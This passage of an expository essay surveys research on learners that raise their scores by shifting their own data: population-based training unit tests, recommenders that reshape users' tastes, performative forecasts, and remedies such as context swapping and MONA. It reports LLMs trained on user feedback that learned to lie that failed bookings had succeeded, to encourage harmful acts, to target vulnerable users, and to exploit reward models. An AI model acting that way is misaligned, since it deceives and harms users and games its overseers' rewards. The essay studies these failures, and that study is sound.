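A theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives conditions under which a successful agent's decisions reveal the causal relations in its environment. The theorem considers interventions that change one variable without regard to the others, such as moving an object or curing a disease, and random mixtures of such changes. If an agent makes the best possible decision after every one of these changes, the causal relations among all the variables that affect its success can be reconstructed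 from its decisions, except in rare, finely balanced cases. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

However, the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds across all these changes, whereas the maze agent achieves a perfect score in one unchanging maze without using the link between the signal and the goal. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't identify it. The theorem therefore implies that if an agent's data fit two different causal models equally well, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every change, because some changes would require different decisions under the two models.

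The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. This excludes most reinforcement learning, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar theorem for agents that change their environment and can observe it fully. These agents receive goals such as "reach A and then B", or a choice between two such sequences. Let n be the length of the longest sequence the agent can handle, and suppose that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By seeing which of two sequences the agent pursues, an observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment with an error of at most

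√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has a probability of 50% and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 11 percentage points when n = 51 and about 5 when n = 201. But if an agent pursues only immediate goals, we can learn nothing useful about these probabilities from its choices, even if they are perfect.

Neither theorem covers how an agent acquires its knowledge. It might explore, learn from other agents, or start with correct assumptions. Experience from its own earlier policies can also help, because each was a different way of acting in the same environment. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN's older experience included runs in which the agent took the lower path after a green signal. The smaller buffer discarded those runs, which were the evidence that the signal still mattered on that path.

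## Learners that improve their score by changing the data

An agent that learns the true effects of its actions may use them in ways its designers didn't intend. For example, a recommender might make clicks easier to predict by driving some readers away. Krueger and colleagues studied which training methods lead a learner to do this. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score, and revealed if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. The incentive is pursued if the learner behaves that way, and hidden if it is present but not revealed.

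For example, a model has an incentive to memorise the answers to a test, because doing so could get it a perfect score. Developers normally hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

A recommender may have a revealed incentive to drive readers away but not do so because it can't predict who will leave. A larger model trained in the same way might be able to. To rule out inability as an explanation, Krueger and colleagues built two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. They call them unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on individual parts of a program.

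### Accepting a small error now to avoid a larger one later

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected loss in the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be exactly zero in the next step. Otherwise, y₁ will have variance σ². The variance of y₂ is always 1.

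Suppose σ² is also 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on y₂ and none on y₁. Its prediction adds 0.25 to the loss in each step and removes a loss of 1 from the next. This lowers the total whenever σ² is above 0.25.

Ordinary training hides the incentive. Gradient descent moves each prediction in the direction that would have reduced its latest error, which for y₂ means towards zero on average, and doesn't account for the effect on the next y₁. As expected, learners trained this way passed the test.

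Learners often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. PBT is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer learning process adjusts an inner one. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for y₂ soon has a lower loss than the others, so PBT copies it and the strategy spreads. Adding PBT changed only the training method, not the loss function.

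### A game against one's own last move

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't see. The table shows the agent's reward.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperation represents what they wanted to prevent, an agent giving up reward now to bring about a better situation later.

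Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. With population-based training (PBT), they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and PBT copied the best agents frequently.

One cause of the cooperation was PBT's longer time horizon. PBT compares agents after several steps, by which time cooperation has begun to increase their reward. To check this, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer process that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Agents then learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

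But PBT led to cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. In an example from the paper's appendix, five agents all cooperate and earn 0, each in its own copy of the game. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so PBT copies it over one of the others. The new defector earns 0.5 on its first turn, but the old one now earns −0.5. A step later both earn −0.5, and PBT starts to replace them with cooperators. Cooperation survives because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago and is now receiving the benefit.

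This correlation between present policy and present state can mislead a learner even without meta-learning. The simple form of Q-learning used here keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself sees cooperation mainly after cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection mainly after defection, with a reward of −0.5. Cooperation can therefore have the higher average, because the agent is conditioning on its own action, which is correlated with the previous one. If an intervention changed only the present action, cooperating would earn 0.5 less than defecting, whatever the previous action was.

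In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that chose a random action 10% of the time kept cooperating in 80% to 90% of steps. Whenever its average reward for defecting rose above its average for cooperating, the agent defected several times in a row. Only the first of these defections earned 0.5, so the average for defecting fell again and the agent went back to cooperating. Across 30 runs, including these five, ten agents mostly cooperated. They earned about −0.07 per step, compared with about −0.47 for those that learned to defect, so the causal error increased their reward.

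These failures occurred only when the researchers gave each agent an invented memory of being punished for defecting twice and began the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Otherwise, every agent learned to defect. The correlation can therefore keep cooperation going for a long time, but it didn't start cooperation in this test.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender shows a user an article at the top of the page, users of that type become more interested in similar articles (concept shift). They also become more or less likely to return (covariate shift), depending on how much the article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict clicks.

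The site's data change with or without PBT, because the researchers built both effects into the simulation. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more in total.

At equal accuracy, recommenders trained with PBT had caused more shift than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. Timing may also matter, because PBT reaches a given accuracy sooner, after fewer recommendations that could have changed the users. Accuracy is also partly a result of the shift, since an audience of one type is easier to predict. The 60% threshold is therefore weak evidence of how capable a real recommender would have to be to exploit the incentive.

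### Moving learners between environments

The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of its environment after each step. When an agent cooperates, the benefit then goes to the next agent in that copy. This lowers the cooperating agent's reward relative to the others, so PBT stops spreading its policy. Swapping also breaks the correlation that distorted Q-learning's results, because the previous action in each copy came from another agent.

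In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exception was a population of only ten agents with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the news site, swapping made little difference to the shift under PBT, and without PBT it slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies of the site diverge. If sports fans come to dominate one audience and readers of political news another, a recommender that moves between them has to make different predictions for each. Another likely reason is that the recommender can change the data without lowering its current score, because recommending what readers already like scores well immediately and also strengthens their taste for it. In the unit tests, a learner has to give up some of its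 current score to change the data, and swapping removes the later gain that would make up for the loss.

### Recommenders that change people's tastes

PBT isn't needed to reveal the incentive in a recommender that plans ahead. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement with ones that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The simulated users' tastes lie on a circle and gradually move towards whatever the users expect to find on the site. Users choose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a recommender can engage them more there.

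The long-term recommender drove most users into one of these regions. The short-term recommender had the same effect, but a much weaker one. This agrees with Krueger and colleagues' warning that hiding an incentive doesn't prevent the behaviour from happening by accident.

To detect unwanted changes, Carroll and colleagues also scored the chosen items by users' initial tastes and by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. They then trained a third recommender to maximise the sum of all three scores.

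| Tastes used to score the items | Short-term | Long-term | Long-term, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users of the long-term recommender chose items that had no value by their original tastes. The third recommender avoided this, but its engagement was almost 30% lower than the long-term recommender's, a large loss for a company that earns money from engagement.

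A real site can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. A model trained on these histories ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the harmful one's score. For a long-term recommender trained inside this model without the extra scores, the estimated sum of the three scores was 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. For one trained with them, the estimate was 15.15 and the true sum was 15.52. One would expect this pattern if the first recommender had learned to exploit errors in its simulator. The method also needs overlap, so the histories must come from varied recommenders.

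The researchers designed their simulated users to have tastes worth manipulating, so the experiment can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people's tastes. But commercial recommenders do use long horizons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that rewards recommendations for longer sessions and for getting people to use the site for things beyond their established interests. The system increased engagement and retention in A/B tests, and Pinterest has deployed it in several parts of the site. Those gains could come from helping people discover things they enjoy, changing their tastes to suit the site, or both.

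### Language models trained on user feedback

Language models can influence the people who rate them in more ways than a list of videos can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). After each round, they collected ratings of the updated model and trained it again. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.

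Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The model's attempt to book a ticket failed, which users couldn't see. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
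- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Only some of these results involve auto-induced shift in the full sense. In the advice setting, the simulation assumed that users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the next reply more highly, so the model raised its score by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the users already liked encouragement, and the model only had to learn this. Because the reward came immediately, a shorter horizon wouldn't have hidden the incentive.

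When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognise them from their descriptions and target them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with users).

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and more often steered users away from making one, which the filter was less likely to catch.

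Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. With conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the models behaved no worse than with one or two. The study therefore shows that language models can learn to manipulate people for quick approval, but it doesn't establish whether they would learn to change people gradually for a later reward.

A similar but milder case occurred with real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off,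 but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it. A test that measures whether people like a model can't detect that they like it for the wrong reasons. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after releasing it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, explains why user ratings mislead. Users often give no rating when a model asks a useful clarifying question, and often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common. The developers therefore decided not to use models that predict these ratings as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, but they still use those models to help choose responses for the training data.

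The chat model's main reward came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences. When the reward model compared responses on user conversations, it preferred the chat model's twelfth version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet in an A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The chat model had exploited errors in the reward model, and the developers now aim to keep this win rate below 65%. The limit is meant to stop such errors from reducing engagement, but it doesn't protect users if the most engaging model is bad for them.

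In a further experiment, the developers found a feedback loop within the conversations. They removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the developers attribute to the chat model imitating earlier turns.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

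A forecaster can face the same incentive without any training on feedback. Statisticians score forecasters with proper scoring rules, such as squared error, which give the best expected score to those who report their true beliefs. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956.

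Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast. If it gives a probability of p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is self-fulfilling at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the last term is zero. The table compares these forecasts with two others.

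| Forecast | True probability of a bank run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecaster gets the lowest error by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement makes a run almost certain. Of the three accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% have the same error, although announcing 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and announcing 90% probably ruins it.

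Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast where another forecast scores better. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

Suppose each extra point in the forecast moves the true probability by α points. With squared error, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the true probability by α · |p − ½| if p is strictly between 0 and 1. This formula gives the gap of almost seven points for the optimal loan model, where α was 0.2 and p was 83.3%. With the same α, the gap can approach ten points when p is near 0 or 1.

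For events with two possible outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the gap as small as the designer likes, but it then penalizes errors very unevenly. Suppose α is 0.5 and the designer wants a gap of at most 0.7 points. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes a small error near a probability of two-thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. A forecaster trained with this rule would have little reason to be accurate near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every way people might react.

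A better solution is to stop the forecaster from taking its influence into account. If it repeatedly changes its forecast to match the frequency of bank runs that followed its previous forecast, it ends at 10% when it starts below 60%, and at 90% when it starts above. Both forecasts are performatively stable, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts, not on the score. The forecaster therefore has no incentive to cause a run, but it may still cause one.

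*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a forecaster that reports a set of values and treats all the self-fulfilling ones equally. The forecaster no longer chooses between 10% and 90%, but its answer is less definite. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

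### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen after each possible decision, so that the forecast no longer affects the outcome it describes. But the forecaster can then try to influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from earlier work, in which a manager wants a project to succeed. Plan A succeeds half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. The forecaster is scored only on the plan the manager chooses, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

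If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses plan A, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives plan A only a 20% chance, the manager chooses plan B. The expected score then rises to 0.25 · ln 0.25 + 0.75 · ln 0.75, or −0.56, because plan B's outcome is easier to predict than plan A's.

Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by its own original score minus the other's. The manager believes the more optimistic forecast for each plan. If one forecaster lies about plan A and the other is honest, the manager still chooses plan A, and the liar scores 0.22 less than its rival. If both lie, the manager chooses plan B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Steering the manager toward a more predictable plan no longer helps a forecaster, because it raises both original scores equally.

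The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The proof also fits a single manager better than a bank run, where thousands of depositors decide for themselves. In a simple simulation, training with these competitive scores could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

Most forecasting models learn from past data by gradient descent, which doesn't reward them for influencing events. Hudson lists four ways they might come to influence events anyway. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Selection might favour models that influence events, as PBT did and as competition between companies could. A model trained on historical data might behave differently once it can affect the outcome. Finally, future developers might use training methods that don't rely on gradients.

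### Shorter and longer horizons

The remedies for sycophancy and for preference shifts conflict. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should make flattery less rewarding if users eventually tire of it. But in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender with the longer horizon changed people's tastes the most.

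*MONA* (2025) tries to keep the benefits of foresight without rewarding a model for the long-term results it produces. It trains the model only on the reward for its next action, but this reward includes an overseer's judgement of the action's likely long-term effects. The model can't gain from a plan that the overseer doesn't understand, even if the plan would work. But the method depends on the overseer's judgement, so an overseer who likes flattery would still reward it.

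A company can also reintroduce a long horizon by accident. *CharacterFlywheel* trains its model on single responses but compares versions by a week of engagement and uses the results to choose training methods. This resembles PBT, with the company as the outer process. A company compares only a few versions, so the selection is much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' tests, where large populations failed most often. Still, training on single responses doesn't guarantee that the incentive stays hidden.

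Luo and colleagues found that sleep reminders increased late-night viewing for weeks, and they recommend judging a platform's interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system. This can reveal harm that a one-week test misses. But if the company then keeps whichever version has the best long-term figures, it may choose one that scores well by making users easier to satisfy.

Penalising changes in taste avoids this only if someone decides which changes are harmful. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it means to serve people whose preferences the system can alter. Each definition either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, a music service scored on its users' original tastes will be marked down when they come to love jazz, but one scored on their later tastes can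 succeed by teaching them to like whatever is cheapest to supply.
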